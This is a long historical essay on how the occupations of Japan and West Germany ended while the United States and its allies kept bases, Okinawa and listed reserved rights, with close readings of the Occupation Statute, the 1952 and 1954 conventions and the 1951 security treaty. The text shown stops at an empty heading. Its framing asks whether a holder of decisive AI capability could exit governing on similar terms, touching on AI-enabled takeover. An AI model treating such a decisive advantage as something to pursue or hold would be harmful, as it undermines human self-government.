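# Bases and reserved rights kept after the occupations of Japan and Germany, and whether a holder of decisive AI could follow the example

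## How the occupations ended and what stayed behind

At the end of the Second World War, the Allies occupied Germany and Japan and took control of their governments. They gave most of that control back over the next ten years. When the occupation of Japan ended in 1952 and that of West Germany in 1955, American troops stayed in both countries, and British and French troops stayed in West Germany. The Allies also kept legal powers over some German questions until the settlement of 1990. The United States continued to govern Okinawa and neighbouring islands south of mainland Japan, and did not return Okinawa until 1972.

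Handing back government while keeping some forces, territory or legal powers is a partial exit. The outgoing power usually describes what it keeps as a security backstop, meaning power held in reserve for attack or breakdown and not for everyday government. The host country regains formal sovereignty, which is legally recognised authority over its own internal and external affairs, but the limits that remain in practice can be very large. Deutschlandmuseum's *A return to limited sovereignty for West Germany* describes two grants from 1955. In May the Western Allies recognised West Germany as having "the full power of a sovereign state", and in September the Soviet Union granted East Germany "full sovereignty". Moscow still issued directives to the East German party leadership, and in 1957 it imposed a treaty that allowed the Soviet army to intervene if security was under threat. The two grants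 were worded so similarly that a reader could not have told the two countries' situations apart from the wording alone.

The choice the Allies faced may come up again with artificial intelligence. An AI holder is a state, company or coalition whose AI system gives it decisive capability, an advantage large enough to defeat or disarm everyone else (also called a decisive strategic advantage). Could an AI holder give up governing, or never start, on terms like those of the 1950s, keeping only enough power to stop an attack or a collapse? The Allies ended their occupations while they feared the Soviet Union and wanted German and Japanese help against it. An AI holder would have no rival that strong and might not need anyone's help.

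### Four occupiers in Germany, one in Japan

Germany surrendered unconditionally on 8 May 1945. On 5 June the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union and France (the Four Powers) declared that they were assuming "supreme authority" over the country, including the powers of every state and municipal government (quoted in Frowein, *Germany Reunited*, 1991). France was a late addition. According to the State Department's *The United States and Germany, 1945-1955* (1955), Stalin agreed at the Yalta conference in February 1945 that the French could have an occupation zone if it came out of the American and British ones. He reluctantly accepted that France should also sit on the Allied Control Council, through which the four were to run Germany together.

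The Council never worked. Each member had a veto, and the State Department counted 69 Soviet vetoes in a pamphlet it published for the American public in the month West Germany became sovereign. The department blamed Moscow for nearly everything in the pamphlet, but also mentioned that in 1946 the French would accept central German agencies only if the Saar, a coal and steel district on their border, lay outside them. Frowein spreads the blame more evenly, writing that the Allies were unable or unwilling to agree on common standards for the occupation. By September 1946 the American Secretary of State, James Byrnes, was complaining that the Council was "neither governing Germany nor allowing Germany to govern itself". The Soviet side walked out in March 1948.

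Japan could also have been divided. On 16 August 1945 Stalin demanded the northern part of Hokkaido, the northernmost of the main islands, as a Soviet occupation area. Truman refused on the 18th and that day approved a plan that avoided a divided occupation, according to the National Diet Library chronology. Five days later Washington also turned down a British demand for an Allied committee to control Japan. Aruga, in *The Problem of Security Treaty Revision* (1985), says the Americans were firm because they had already had trouble with the Soviet Union over former enemy countries in Europe, and had done so much of the fighting in the Pacific that they could insist. The occupation remained Allied in name, and its head, General Douglas MacArthur, was titled Supreme Commander for the Allied Powers, but the United States held the real power over policy.

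Having one occupier instead of four affected how the occupation of Japan ended. MacArthur announced on 9 September 1945 that he would control Japan through its existing government. Aruga argues that Japan, unlike Germany, survived as a political entity because the whole country was effectively under American control. So there was always a government in Tokyo that the occupier could hand power back to. In Germany the central and state governments had disintegrated, so the Western Allies had to help create a new state before they could hand over power, and they did so in only part of the country.

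### Constitutions written under occupation

Both countries had constitutions and elected governments years before they regained sovereignty. Japan's constitution was written quickly and under heavy American pressure. The Japanese government began studying changes to its 1889 constitution in October 1945, after MacArthur's headquarters suggested "liberalization". The National Diet Library's *Outline* (2003) recounts that on 13 February 1946 headrquarters rejected the Japanese proposal and handed over its own draft, which the Americans had finished the day before. The library dates the cabinet's acceptance, in effect, of that draft to 22 February. Japanese officials then reworked the text. The library describes the final constitution as a product of forces both inside and outside the country. That is fair with regard to public demand for democracy, but a cabinet with nine days to consider its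 occupier's draft was not choosing freely. The constitution took effect on 3 May 1947, according to the heading of Project Gutenberg's *The Constitution of Japan, 1946* (1946). Its Article 9 renounced war, and Japanese governments later cited it when Washington pressed them to rearm.

The Germans had more say in their new constitution than the Japanese did. On 1 July 1948 the three Western military governors authorised the heads of the eleven western states to convene a constituent assembly. It met in Bonn from September under Konrad Adenauer, later the first chancellor, and finished in May 1949. Its members called the result a Basic Law and treated it as provisional until Germany was reunified. About 80 percent of adults voted that August in what the State Department describes as the first free general election in Germany since 1932. An Occupation Statute gave the new government considerable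 autonomy but reserved certain essential powers for an Allied High Commission.

West Germany had an elected government for more than five years before the occupation ended, and Japan had its new constitution for almost five. A first free election is therefore not enough to show that an occupier has really left.

### The main dates

- 21 September 1949: the Federal Republic of Germany (West Germany) comes into being in the American, British and French zones. The Soviet authorities set up the German Democratic Republic (East Germany) on 7 October.
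- 8 September 1951: Japan signs a peace treaty in San Francisco. The University of Pittsburgh's history of the occupation puts the number of Allied nations represented at the signing at forty-eight. China and the Soviet Union stay outside the agreement.
- 28 April 1952: the peace treaty takes effect and the occupation of mainland Japan ends.
- 5 May 1955: the occupation regime in West Germany ends. The Allies keep their reserved rights, which are powers over Berlin, Germany as a whole and the security of their own troops.
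- 15 May 1972: Okinawa returns to Japanese administration.
- 12 September 1990: the two German states and the Four Powers sign a final settlement. The Four Powers suspend their remaining rights on 3 October, the day Germany unites, and the treaty enters into force on 15 March 1991.

### Why Washington wanted to leave and to stay

On 24 April 1950, two months before the Korean War, Secretary of State Dean Acheson urged the Secretary of Defense and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to consider an alternative to the occupation of Japan. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1950) records him arguing that the situation would otherwise deteriorate, because the Japanese increasingly wanted to be free of military control. He said that any occupation, "however ably conducted, begins after a certain time to run downhill", and that at some point the occupier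 has to fix its military requirements in a new arrangement and make concessions in return. He also did not want American bases among a hostile population.

The military men agreed with the general proposition but still opposed a treaty. The previous December they had called one "premature" and set two conditions, that American forces remain in Japan and that the Soviet Union and the new Communist government of China both sign. Neither government would sign a treaty that left American forces there, so Acheson called the word "premature" a masterpiece of understatement, according to his own department's record. Admiral Forrest Sherman thought the United States had to either hold the island line of Japan, Okinawa and the Philippines or fall back to Guam and the Philippines. In March, Tracy Voorhees, the Under Secretary of the Army, had suggested a compromise in which a treaty would settle political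 and economic matters while the occupation's controls stayed in force for security purposes. That too would have been a partial exit, but it would have conceded much less to Japan than the eventual settlement did.

Bases mattered so much because American war plans had changed. Planners at first wanted only to deny Japan's industry to an enemy, but by 1949 they saw the country as a place from which to attack the Soviet Union (Gallicchio 2023, *Korea and Japan in US Strategy, 1945-1955*). The air force wanted Japan's airfields, and the navy wanted the port of Yokosuka. The Joint Chiefs were ready to block any peace treaty that did not guarantee them the bases they thought necessary.

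North Korea invaded the South on 25 June 1950. The war at first looked likely to delay a Japanese settlement, but Aruga writes that Washington soon wanted Japanese sovereignty restored as quickly as possible, because it now badly wanted Japan to rearm. The Defense Department came to agree, and on 8 September Truman authorised negotiations with other governments. In *The Secretary of State to the Secretary of Defense (Marshall)*, Acheson (1951) sent over for approval a draft of Truman's instructions to the chief negotiator, John Foster Dulles. Under the draft, Dulles was to press on without waiting for the fighting in Korea to turn, and the United States would commit "substantial armed force" to the defence of the island chain. The main purpose of the settlement was to bring Japan in on the non-communist side.

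The evidence suggests that the plan to end the occupation and keep the bases predated the Korean War, and that the war mostly sped it up and settled the dispute inside Washington. Gallicchio cites the historian Roger Dingman's finding that American and Japanese negotiators were already close to agreement on terms before the invasion. The Japanese prime minister, Shigeru Yoshida, wanted American forces to stay after a treaty and was willing to offer bases. The Secretary of Defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs seem to have softened their positions during talks with MacArthur in Tokyo that June, at about the time the war began.

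The Korean War had a larger effect in Germany. The State Department had insisted since 1946 that the country stay disarmed, while the Joint Chiefs were planning to arm it, at first without the diplomats' knowledge. In a dissertation, Goldberg (2012) dates the American decision to arm West Germany to September 1950 and treats it as a reaction to the war in Korea. Germany, like Korea, was divided, with a Soviet-backed government in one half, and the East German authorities were training armed police units. Also in September 1950, the United States, Britain and France (the Three Powers) announced that they would reinforce their troops in Germany and treat any attack on West Germany or Berlin as an attack on themselves. The State Department describes this guarantee as the "transition from occupation to defense mission". Washington later announced that it would add four divisions to the two it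 already had in Europe.

Adenauer's government and the opposition agreed that Germans would join the defence of Europe only as equals and that the Occupation Statute had to end. The Allies accepted the principle but tied West German sovereignty to a planned European army. When the French parliament stopped that plan in August 1954, sovereignty was delayed too. New agreements that October brought the country into NATO instead. Dulles, by then Secretary of State, had warned in July that a further "denial of sovereignty" risked political developments inside West Germany that could alarm its neighbours, much the same worry Acheson had had about Japan.

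The occupiers feared the Soviet Union, so they gave up government to gain willing allies but kept some rights so that they could station troops in Japan and Germany.

### Three arrangements

The occupiers ended up with three different answers to the question of what to keep.

| Place | What the occupier kept | Who governed | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| West Germany | A written list of powers, and troops | An elected German government | 1955 to 1990, with some powers over troop security lapsing in 1968 |
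| Mainland Japan | Bases | An elected Japanese government | From 1952; American forces are still there |
| Okinawa | The whole administration, and bases | The United States | Until 1972 |

The Allies gave West Germany authority over everything except a named set of reserved rights, so Frowein calls the country sovereign "in almost all respects". Dulles told President Eisenhower that Allied troops would no longer be there by right of conquest but would stay under a new agreement that Germany made voluntarily and its parliament approved.

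The Allies kept no such list in mainland Japan. Under the *Treaty of Peace with Japan* (1951), in "The World and Japan" Database, they recognised the "full sovereignty" of the Japanese people and agreed to withdraw all occupation forces within 90 days. The same article allowed foreign troops to stay by agreement with Japan, and a security treaty signed at the same time provided that agreement. Many of the soldiers therefore never had to move. According to Gallicchio, the United States kept more than two thousand bases and installations on the main islands.

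The United States kept governing Okinawa after the occupation of Japan ended, so the exit was partial only from Tokyo's point of view. The peace treaty gave the United States "all and any powers of administration, legislation and jurisdiction" there. Japan kept what Dulles called residual sovereignty, which in effect meant that it held title to Okinawa but did not govern it. Eisenhower promised in January 1954 to maintain the Okinawan bases "indefinitely", according to an online *Chronology* of the island's American years.

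The outcomes of these three arrangements can't be attributed to their designs alone. West Germany was half of a divided country and had to deal with three Western powers, while Japan had to deal with one. The two Japanese arrangements also depended on each other. The *Chronology* records that the 3rd Marine Division moved from Japan to Okinawa in 1955 and 1956. Part of the reduction in the American presence on the mainland therefore increased it on Okinawa, where the people living next to the new camps had no national government of their own to complain to.

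## Choosing what to keep: West Germany's list of reserved powers

In June 1945 the Four Powers claimed authority over everything a German government could do. The three western powers then spent almost ten years narrowing that claim to a list of reserved powers. They issued the Occupation Statute in 1949, loosened it in 1951, signed a treaty to replace it in 1952, and rewrote the treaty in 1954 before it took effect. The rewritten version came into force on 5 May 1955.

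### The Occupation Statute

The Occupation Statute gave West Germany's federal and state governments full legislative, executive and judicial powers except in nine reserved fields, according to *Text of the Occupation Statute of Germany (Bonn, 12 May 1949)* (2003), from CVCE, a Luxembourg archive of documents on European history. The reserved fields were disarmament, the Ruhr and reparations, foreign affairs, refugees, foreign trade, the use of outside aid, prisoners of the occupation courts, respect for the German constitutions, and the "protection, prestige, and security" of Allied forces. The last field could cover almost anything because it included the forces' prestige.

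The list did not really limit the Allies, because under paragraph 3 they could resume full authority, in whole or in part, if they considered this essential to security, to preserving democratic government or to meeting their international obligations. They only had to tell the Germans first what they had decided and why. They also reviewed German laws before those laws took effect. An amendment to the Basic Law needed their express approval, and any other law took effect 21 days after they received it unless they objected. One permitted ground for objecting was that the law conflicted with the Basic Law, so foreign officials could overrule an elected parliament's interpretation of its own constitution.

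The Germans could legislate even in the reserved fields if they notified the Allies first and the Allies did not direct otherwise. The Allies also promised to review the Statute within 18 months, aiming to expand the German authorities' responsibilities.

The Allies kept that promise two weeks before the deadline. Their revision of 7 March 1951 consists mostly of small cuts (*First Instrument of Revision of the Occupation Statute for Germany*, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian). They removed the field covering outside aid from the list. They kept foreign affairs on it but agreed to let West Germany conduct its own foreign relations as far as security and their other obligations allowed. In a further order, they authorised the West German government to set up a foreign ministry (*Decision of the Allied High Commission for Germany*, also published by the office).

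The change to the power over foreign trade is the one most worth copying. The Allies now kept control only for named purposes, and two of these would end without anyone having to decide later whether the Germans had earned the power back. The Allies would hold West Germany to the principles of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade until it joined the agreement, and to those of the International Monetary Fund until it joined the Fund.

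Ordinary laws now took effect without review. The Allies could still annul them, but no longer for conflicting with the Basic Law. Constitutional amendments still needed Allied approval, and paragraph 3 did not change.

### What Adenauer offered and what he resisted

By the autumn of 1951 the Allies wanted West German soldiers and were ready to give up the Statute to get them. On 24 September François-Poncet, the French High Commissioner, told Adenauer what the three foreign ministers had decided in Washington. According to his *Statement by the Chairman of the Allied High Commission for Germany*, the Allies would give up their veto over laws and their right to resume full authority. They would keep rights in "three fields only", namely Germany as a whole, Berlin, and the stationing and security of their troops.

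The list of three reserved powers slightly understated what the Allies kept, because it left out controls that were not in the main treaty. In the same statement, François-Poncet announced that limits on aircraft manufacture, certain weapons and atomic research would continue under a separate agreement. Allied control groups would also stay until they had finished breaking up the coal and steel companies.

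Adenauer had already proposed much of the list himself, in a draft treaty he handed over on 30 August. The American High Commissioner, John J. McCloy, sent the draft to Washington. *The United States High Commissioner for Germany (McCloy) to the Acting Secretary* shows that it left the Allies their rights over Berlin and reunification. It also allowed them to restore order, after consulting Bonn, if war or serious internal disturbance overwhelmed the German authorities. But Adenauer wanted a tribunal with a neutral chairman to settle any dispute.

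The two sides disagreed mainly about where the rights came from. *The United States High Commissioner for Germany (McCloy) to the Secretary*, dated 2 October, reports a meeting the day before at which Adenauer said he would grant by contract the rights the Allies now claimed under their declaration of June 1945, but would not accept the declaration as their source. He argued that supreme authority was indivisible, so an occupier that merely stopped using it in certain fields could start again. On that view, a list of reserved rights fully states the holder's powers only if the host has granted them. Otherwise it shows only which powers the holder has chosen to keep using, and the holder could resume the others.

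The High Commissioners replied that their right to be in Berlin came from the 1945 declaration and that they could not give it up in exchange for an uncertain legal theory. They were thinking more of the Soviet Union than of Bonn. Two days later, McCloy reported in a second telegram, *The United States High Commissioner for Germany (McCloy) to the Secretary*, that the parties had moved closer. Adenauer might accept the rights over Berlin and Germany as a whole if the treaty did not mention the declaration. The eventual text refers to rights "heretofore exercised or held" by the Three Powers, without stating their origin. Each side could keep its own theory, but the Allies had what they needed because the wording did not give up the 1945 basis.

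Adenauer had good reasons to settle. He accepted that the Allies needed special rights over Berlin and reunification, and he told them that Germany too had a strong interest in preserving democracy. He said he could handle Soviet approaches to the Germans if the Allies helped him restore sovereignty. He was also under pressure at home and needed a settlement that made joining the West look better than holding out for reunification. McCloy could not tell whether Adenauer's objections were tactics or an honest estimate of what the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, would pass, though they were probably both.

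### The treaty of 1952 and its amendment

The Three Powers and West Germany signed the Convention on Relations on 26 May 1952. It could not take effect without the planned European army, so it fell into limbo when that plan failed. The Office of the Historian's *Telegraphic Summary by the United States Delegation* records that, at talks in London in October 1954, the West Germans would rather have had a short declaration restoring sovereignty than a revived convention. The French wanted to keep the 1952 agreements and amend them. The Americans, followed by the British, warned that if nothing had happened by 1 January they might have to consider acting alone in their own zones. The convention was amended, as the French wanted, but the changes were large. The table compares the original text, from CVCE's *Convention on relations between the Three Powers and the FRG*, with the amended text,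 from FCDO's *Convention on Relations between the Three Powers and the Federal Republic* (1959) in the British foreign ministry's treaty collection.

| Article | 1952 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | West Germany has full authority over its affairs, "except as provided" in the convention | West Germany has "the full authority of a sovereign State" |
| 2 | The Three Powers keep rights over their troops, Berlin and Germany as a whole, and West Germany must do nothing prejudicial to them | The Three Powers keep rights and responsibilities over Berlin and Germany as a whole, including reunification and a peace settlement |
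| 4 | Troops stay by retained right; the Three Powers consult Bonn if the military situation permits | Troops stay by retained right until West Germany's contribution to defence begins, and then by a separate agreement with Bonn |
| 5 | The Three Powers may proclaim a state of emergency | The Three Powers may use their troop-security rights only with Bonn's agreement, and only until German law provides similar powers |
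| 7 | All four aim at a united, democratic Germany; West Germany may make no agreement that impairs Allied rights | The same aim, without the restriction |

The new Article 1 probably mattered least, although it sounds like the biggest change. It dropped the exception from the sentence about sovereignty, but the Three Powers kept their rights in Article 2. West Germany gained more from the removal of a clause in that second article. The 1952 text had required it to refrain from "any action prejudicial" to Allied rights, a duty that could have covered most of its foreign policy.

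The negotiators had the most trouble with Article 4 in 1954. According to the Office of the Historian's *Report by the Bonn Working Group*, the Three Powers held that their right to station troops came from agreements with the Soviet Union, covered all of Germany and could not be divided. The West Germans answered that a right could not be both reserved and contractual, and that the Allies could give up their right to station troops for the western part of the country. The two sides had roughly swapped arguments since 1951, when Adenauer said that Allied authority could not be divided.

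The ministers did both. In the amended article, the Three Powers kept the right to station troops as far as they needed it for Berlin and for Germany as a whole. They added that they wished to use it in West Germany only "in full accord" with Bonn, and West Germany gave its consent in a separate convention on the presence of foreign forces. The arrangement was untidy, but it let the Three Powers tell Moscow that they had conceded nothing and tell West German voters that the troops were there by invitation.

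Disarmament controls, first on the 1949 list, got a similar end date. Under FCDO's *Protocol on the Termination of the Occupation Regime in the Federal Republic* (1959), the Allies kept these powers only until West Germany's defence contribution began. Until then, a commission with one member from each of the three Allies and one from West Germany applied the controls by majority vote.

### What the emergency power lost

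The emergency power was the closest thing on the list to a general security backstop. Under the 1952 text, the Three Powers could proclaim a state of emergency in all or part of West Germany in response to an attack on the country or Berlin, subversion of the democratic order, a serious disturbance of public order, or a grave threat of any of these. They could do so only if West Germany and the planned European army were unable to cope and the situation endangered Allied forces. But the Three Powers judged the danger themselves, and although they had to consult Bonn as fully as possible, they did not need its consent. They could then take whatever measures were necessary to restore order and protect their troops.

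The emergency power had some limits. The proclamation had to name the area it covered and could last no longer than necessary. If Bonn asked the Three Powers to end the emergency and they did not do so within thirty days, Bonn could take the matter to the Council of NATO, where all three had seats but West Germany, in 1952, had none. If the Council found the emergency no longer justified, the Three Powers had to restore normal conditions.

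Adenauer had tried to avoid this, and by October 1951 he wanted to limit the power to military commanders dealing with an attack from abroad or protecting their troops during disorder. He also wanted a court to review emergency action afterwards. The British High Commissioner, Ivone Kirkpatrick, argued that the best protection against a putsch was to let its would-be leaders know in advance that the machinery to stop them existed. McCloy said the United States could not allow a neutral arbiter to call its commanders to account. The Allies won both points in 1952.

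In the 1954 amendment they gave most of it back:

- They lost the power to proclaim a state of emergency, and with it the express authority to take any measures needed to restore order throughout an area.
- They could no longer decide alone. They could use their remaining security rights only with the West German government's agreement that circumstances required it.
- They could not keep the rights indefinitely. The rights would lapse once German authorities had similar powers under German law, including the ability to deal with a serious disturbance of public order. That happened in 1968.

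The article also no longer contained the old clause allowing a commander to act at once if his forces were in imminent danger, though a commander under attack would probably not have waited for an agreement anyway. What remained was vaguer. The 1952 text had conditions for using the powers, a time limit of sorts and an appeal. The 1954 text refers only to rights that "relate to the protection of the security of armed forces", which in practice included mail and telephone surveillance. Bonn's veto replaced the old safeguards. This was an improvement for the use of troops to restore order, because the Three Powers would have interpreted the old conditions themselves. But the veto gave citizens much less protection from powers that the Three Powers and the West German government might both want to use quietly.

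The wording is also unclear. The Three Powers had to consult first unless the military situation ruled it out, and they needed agreement. Read literally, the exception applies only to consultation, but nobody can obtain a government's agreement without consulting it.

The lapse clause was the best piece of drafting in the treaty, since it let West Germany end the power by passing a law, without having to persuade the Allies that the danger had passed. That law had to give German authorities powers similar to those the parliament wanted to take from the Allies. The treaty does not state who decides whether the German powers are similar enough, and Article 9, in the FCDO's text, keeps that question out of every court.

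### Why Berlin stayed under occupation law

The Three Powers would not exchange their existing rights in Berlin for rights granted by West Germany. The city lay inside East Germany, and the Soviet Union had blockaded its western sectors in 1948 and 1949. Allied troops were there under wartime agreements with Moscow and the declaration of 1945. Letting Berlin become an ordinary West German state would have weakened the Allies' case for being there. They therefore remained the highest authority in Berlin and allowed Germans to govern under them, whereas West Germany held every power not on the reserved list.

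When the western military governors approved the Basic Law in May 1949, they ruled that Berlin could not have voting members in either house of the federal parliament and that the federation could not govern the city. Berlin could send a few representatives to attend (Wilms, 1991, *The Legal Status of Berlin after the Fall of the Wall*). In June 1990, the Allies finally withdrew their objections to Berliners electing their Bundestag members directly and to those members having full votes.

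Federal laws applied in Berlin only after the city's own parliament passed each one again as a Berlin law, under a short covering act. The Allied Kommandatura, the body through which the occupiers ran the city, then had 21 days to object. The Allies had dropped much the same advance check for ordinary West German laws in 1951. Berlin's 1950 constitution declared the city a state of the Federal Republic, but the Kommandatura approved it on condition that that clause was suspended. West German treaties applied to Berlin only if the treaty or Bonn's instrument of adherence mentioned the city.

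Legal protection was also weaker in Berlin. In 1952 the Kommandatura refused to let the city adopt the law on the Federal Constitutional Court. Wilms reports that the court still heard some Berlin cases, but only about federal laws or the acts of federal agencies, not the acts of the city's own authorities. There was no easy remedy against the occupiers either. The European Commission of Human Rights considered that an act of the Allies' joint authority could not be attributed to any one of them and therefore fell within the jurisdiction of none. Sharing a retained power among several holders may restrain them, but here it also meant that a person they harmed had nobody to sue.

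The Federal Constitutional Court always held that Berlin was a West German state whose powers the Allies had limited, but the Allies always denied this. In 1954 the Allies promised Berlin "the greatest possible degree of self-government", according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, but agreed among themselves to keep exercising their rights there under existing procedures. Many residents presumably preferred this to the likely alternative, since the Allied security guarantee covered the city. In practice, there was no comparable reservation for East Berlin, which East Germany made its capital and absorbed much more completely.

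### The dispute over "Germany as a whole"

The Allies could define Berlin on a map, but nobody defined "Germany as a whole". The phrase plainly covered dealings with Moscow over reunification and a peace treaty, but West Germans worried about what else it covered.

The opposition Social Democrats thought it would restrict Germany's freedom to act. Their leader, Kurt Schumacher, already argued that the plans for a joint coal and steel market and a European army would put German industry and manpower at France's disposal. In October 1951 he pressed Adenauer to find out whether West Germany could still negotiate with the Soviet Union on its own. According to McCloy's record, the Allies had undertaken not to talk to Moscow about Germany behind West Germany's back, and they expected the same in return. They also wanted the power to stop "another govt in Ger" from making a deal with the Soviet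 Union that threatened the peace of Europe.

Adenauer agreed to this interpretation. He gave up little by doing so, because he had no such deal in mind and Schumacher might one day be chancellor. But it means the Allies understood that they could use a right they presented as protection against Moscow against a future elected government in Bonn. A designer should be wary when a sitting government consents to a power that would mostly bind its opponents.

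Adenauer's cabinet had the opposite fear, that the Allies might use the phrase to bargain West Germany away. *The United States High Commissioner for Germany (McCloy) to the Department* reports that in May 1952 ministers and coalition leaders worried that new talks with Moscow would restore four-power control before a united Germany had secured its rights. The High Commissioners agreed on a letter stating that the Allies did not read the right as permitting them to "derogate from their undertakings" to West Germany. The letter narrowed the meaning of the phrase without changing the treaty, and the parties carried the 1952 letters over when they amended the treaty two years later.

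Ministers also objected to the clause in Article 7 that barred West Germany from any agreement impairing Allied rights. Jakob Kaiser, the minister responsible for relations with the east, and the ministers of the small German Party wanted it removed because the Social Democrats could say that it blocked reunification. Adenauer thought this was a strong argument but was prepared to keep the clause if the Allies wanted it. The clause was dropped in 1954, and its opponents proved right that the treaty didn't need it.

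That deletion illustrates an advantage of a list, which is that specific items can be removed from it. Between 1949 and 1954 the Allies gave up control of aid, advance review of laws, the right to resume full authority and the power to proclaim an emergency, all without first settling the future of Berlin or Germany. A general claim of authority would have contained nothing as specific to remove. The easiest items to remove were those that named a field and an event that would end Allied control of it.

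"Germany as a whole" had neither, and the vagueness was partly deliberate. The Allies feared that any narrower wording would give Moscow an argument, so they kept the phrase unclear towards Bonn as well. The treaty created a tribunal whose decisions bound both sides, with three members chosen by the Allies, three by West Germany and three neutrals. But under Article 9, neither the tribunal nor any other court had jurisdiction over the rights in Article 2. If West Germany disagreed with the Allies about what the phrase covered, it could ask for consultation and point to the letter of 1952, but it had no way to get a ruling before the treaty of 1990 ended the right.

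## Choosing what to keep: bases in mainland Japan

In mainland Japan the United States kept its forces but no powers of government. The 1951 security treaty gave it the right to station them, and a second agreement settled where they would stay, who would pay for them and which courts would try their members.

The Allies could have kept reserve powers in Japan as well, as Voorhees had suggested. A Commonwealth committee considered a similar plan, with the powers to be used only in an emergency. According to a State Department record, the British diplomat Esler Dening said the committee generally disliked the idea because the Japanese would be restive, the Soviet Union would have excellent propaganda, and nobody would know quite how they stood with the Japanese government and the Supreme Commander. Keeping only bases met the last objection, since there would be one government in Tokyo, but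 it only partly met the other two.

### The terms of the security treaty

"The World and Japan" Database's *Security Treaty Between Japan and the United States of America* (1951) has five short articles. In the first, Japan granted the United States the right to place land, air and sea forces "in and about Japan". The treaty named no sites and set no limit on numbers. It allowed the United States to use the forces in three ways:

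- to help maintain international peace and security in the Far East, an area the treaty did not define;
- to help protect Japan against armed attack from outside;
- to help put down large-scale riots and disturbances, but only if the Japanese government expressly asked and an outside power had instigated the trouble or intervened in it.

The Far East clause was a late addition. In February 1951 the two sides were working from the State Department's *Unsigned Draft of Bilateral Agreement*, under which American forces would be in Japan "solely for the defense of Japan" and would have no authority to intervene in its internal affairs. According to Aruga, the Americans asked for the wider wording in July and the Japanese accepted it. American commanders had thought in these terms for some time. In April 1950 the diplomat Walton Butterworth asked whether the bases were for defence or for attacking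 the Soviet Union. According to the State Department's record, Admiral Sherman replied that the two could not easily be separated. Butterworth pointed out that the difference would matter to the Japanese, because bases used for attack might draw a war onto Japan. Under the treaty as signed, the United States could fight from Japan in a war that did not involve Japan, and did not have to consult Tokyo first. It accepted a duty to consult beforehand only with the new treaty of 1960.

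Japan got better terms on riots than West Germany did in 1952, when the Three Powers could still proclaim an emergency on their own judgment. According to Fearey, in *Minutes—Dulles Mission Staff Meeting February 7*, the Japanese themselves asked for the condition about outside instigation. But the treaty did not settle who would decide whether a foreign power was behind a riot, and a government that wanted American help against its opponents would have had good reason to conclude that one was. The requirement that the Japanese government request help protected it from unwanted intervention, but gave much less protection to the people it might ask the Americans to suppress. Aruga adds that even conservatives who feared communist subversion disliked the clause, because it reminded them of their country's weakness.

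The second article barred Japan from granting bases, or rights of garrison, manoeuvre or transit, to any third power without American consent. The February draft had not mentioned transit. Only this article directly limited what a Japanese government could do, and it prevented Japan from bargaining with one protector by offering bases to another.

The treaty said that American forces "may be utilized" to defend Japan, but it did not require the United States to use them. Japan could not end the treaty alone. It would expire only when both governments thought that the United Nations or some other arrangement could keep the peace in the area. The best clauses in the West German settlement also tied the end of a power to an event, but here the Americans had a veto over whether the event had happened. The United States could withdraw its forces whenever it liked, since it had a right to keep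 them in Japan but no obligation to do so. Japan had asked for a ten-year limit. According to Aruga, the Americans answered that a provisional arrangement did not need one.

### What Dulles wanted and what Yoshida offered

The State Department recorded before Dulles went to Tokyo in January 1951 that he was going to find out whether he could get a "reliable commitment of the Japanese nation to the cause of the free world". For him that meant Japanese rearmament as well as American bases. *Building the Japan-US Alliance, 1951–72* (Nakashima 2016) quotes Japanese notes of Dulles's meeting with Yoshida on 29 January. Yoshida wanted a treaty that Japan could ratify without losing its self-esteem. When Dulles asked what Japan would contribute to the fight for the world's freedom, Yoshida replied that rearmament would weaken the economy and that militarism might return.

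Yoshida readily offered bases but conceded as little as he could on rearmament, citing the constitution, public opinion and the fears of Japan's neighbours. When Dulles kept pressing for a concrete plan, Yoshida gave him a hurriedly written paper promising forces of 50,000 men after the peace treaty took effect.

This refusal made it harder for Yoshida to get a guarantee. The Japanese had proposed that the United States be obliged to defend Japan once the United Nations declared that it had been attacked. Dulles said he could not agree, because the US Senate's 1948 Vandenberg Resolution supported defence pacts only with countries that practised "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid". A disarmed Japan did not qualify. In April he told the Joint Chiefs that there should be "no more free rides" under American protection, according to the State Department's *Memorandum on the Substance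 of Discussions*.

At the same meeting, though, Dulles said that the presence of American forces already protected Japan in practice. An attacker would have had to fight them, whatever the treaty promised. The lack of a guarantee therefore mattered less while the troops were there, but it would have mattered a great deal if Washington had withdrawn them.

Both sides worried about how the arrangement would look. The Americans had first suggested covering the stationing of troops in the peace treaty, but the Japanese asked for a separate treaty, which they thought would be less humiliating. Dulles tried to avoid speaking of the "retention" of American forces because the word suggested that the occupation was continuing (Fearey, *Minutes—Dulles Mission Staff Meeting February 1*), but Washington put the word back into his speech.

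The Diet, Japan's parliament, would vote on the security treaty, but the detailed terms would go into an administrative agreement that needed only the cabinet's approval. Fearey's minutes for 7 February record an American official reporting that this arrangement had "sold" the proposals to the Japanese negotiators, who then accepted them almost unchanged. The Diet approved the treaty in the autumn of 1951, some three months before the administrative agreement was signed, so its members voted for the bases without seeing the detailed terms.

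In *San Francisco* (2001), by Dingman, Tozawa and colleagues, Roger Dingman argues that Washington did not force the bases on Tokyo as a condition of ending the occupation, and that both governments chose them freely before the Korean War. Much of his evidence comes from the naval base at Yokosuka. Its commander, Benton Decker, told his staff in 1946 to act as if the navy would be there for ten or even fifty years. Decker courted local officials and handed out surplus food, and by 1948 about a quarter of the city's residents depended on the American presence for their living. Yoshida attended a banquet there in May 1949. Even so, 87 percent of the city's voters supported a law providing for the eventual return of former Japanese navy property.

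Yoshida volunteered the bases, but he would probably have had to concede them anyway. The Joint Chiefs were prepared to block a treaty without them, and in 1950 the State Department wrote that its choice of security arrangement would depend partly on Japan's willingness to grant them. A refusal would very likely have prolonged the occupation, but American officials did not have to threaten this because Yoshida wanted the troops to stay.

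Dingman's argument is also about whether the Americans would have bases, but Japan did much worse on the terms. It asked for a defence commitment and an end date and got neither. It had some leverage, because the United Nations forces in Korea had bought about $200 million of Japanese goods and services in seven months. When a general on the mission said that the Joint Chiefs did not want the peace treaty ratified during the Korean War, Dulles warned that the Japanese would probably stop helping if they thought their help was delaying the treaty. That gave Washington a reason to hurry, but it does not seem to have won Japan better terms.

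### The Administrative Agreement

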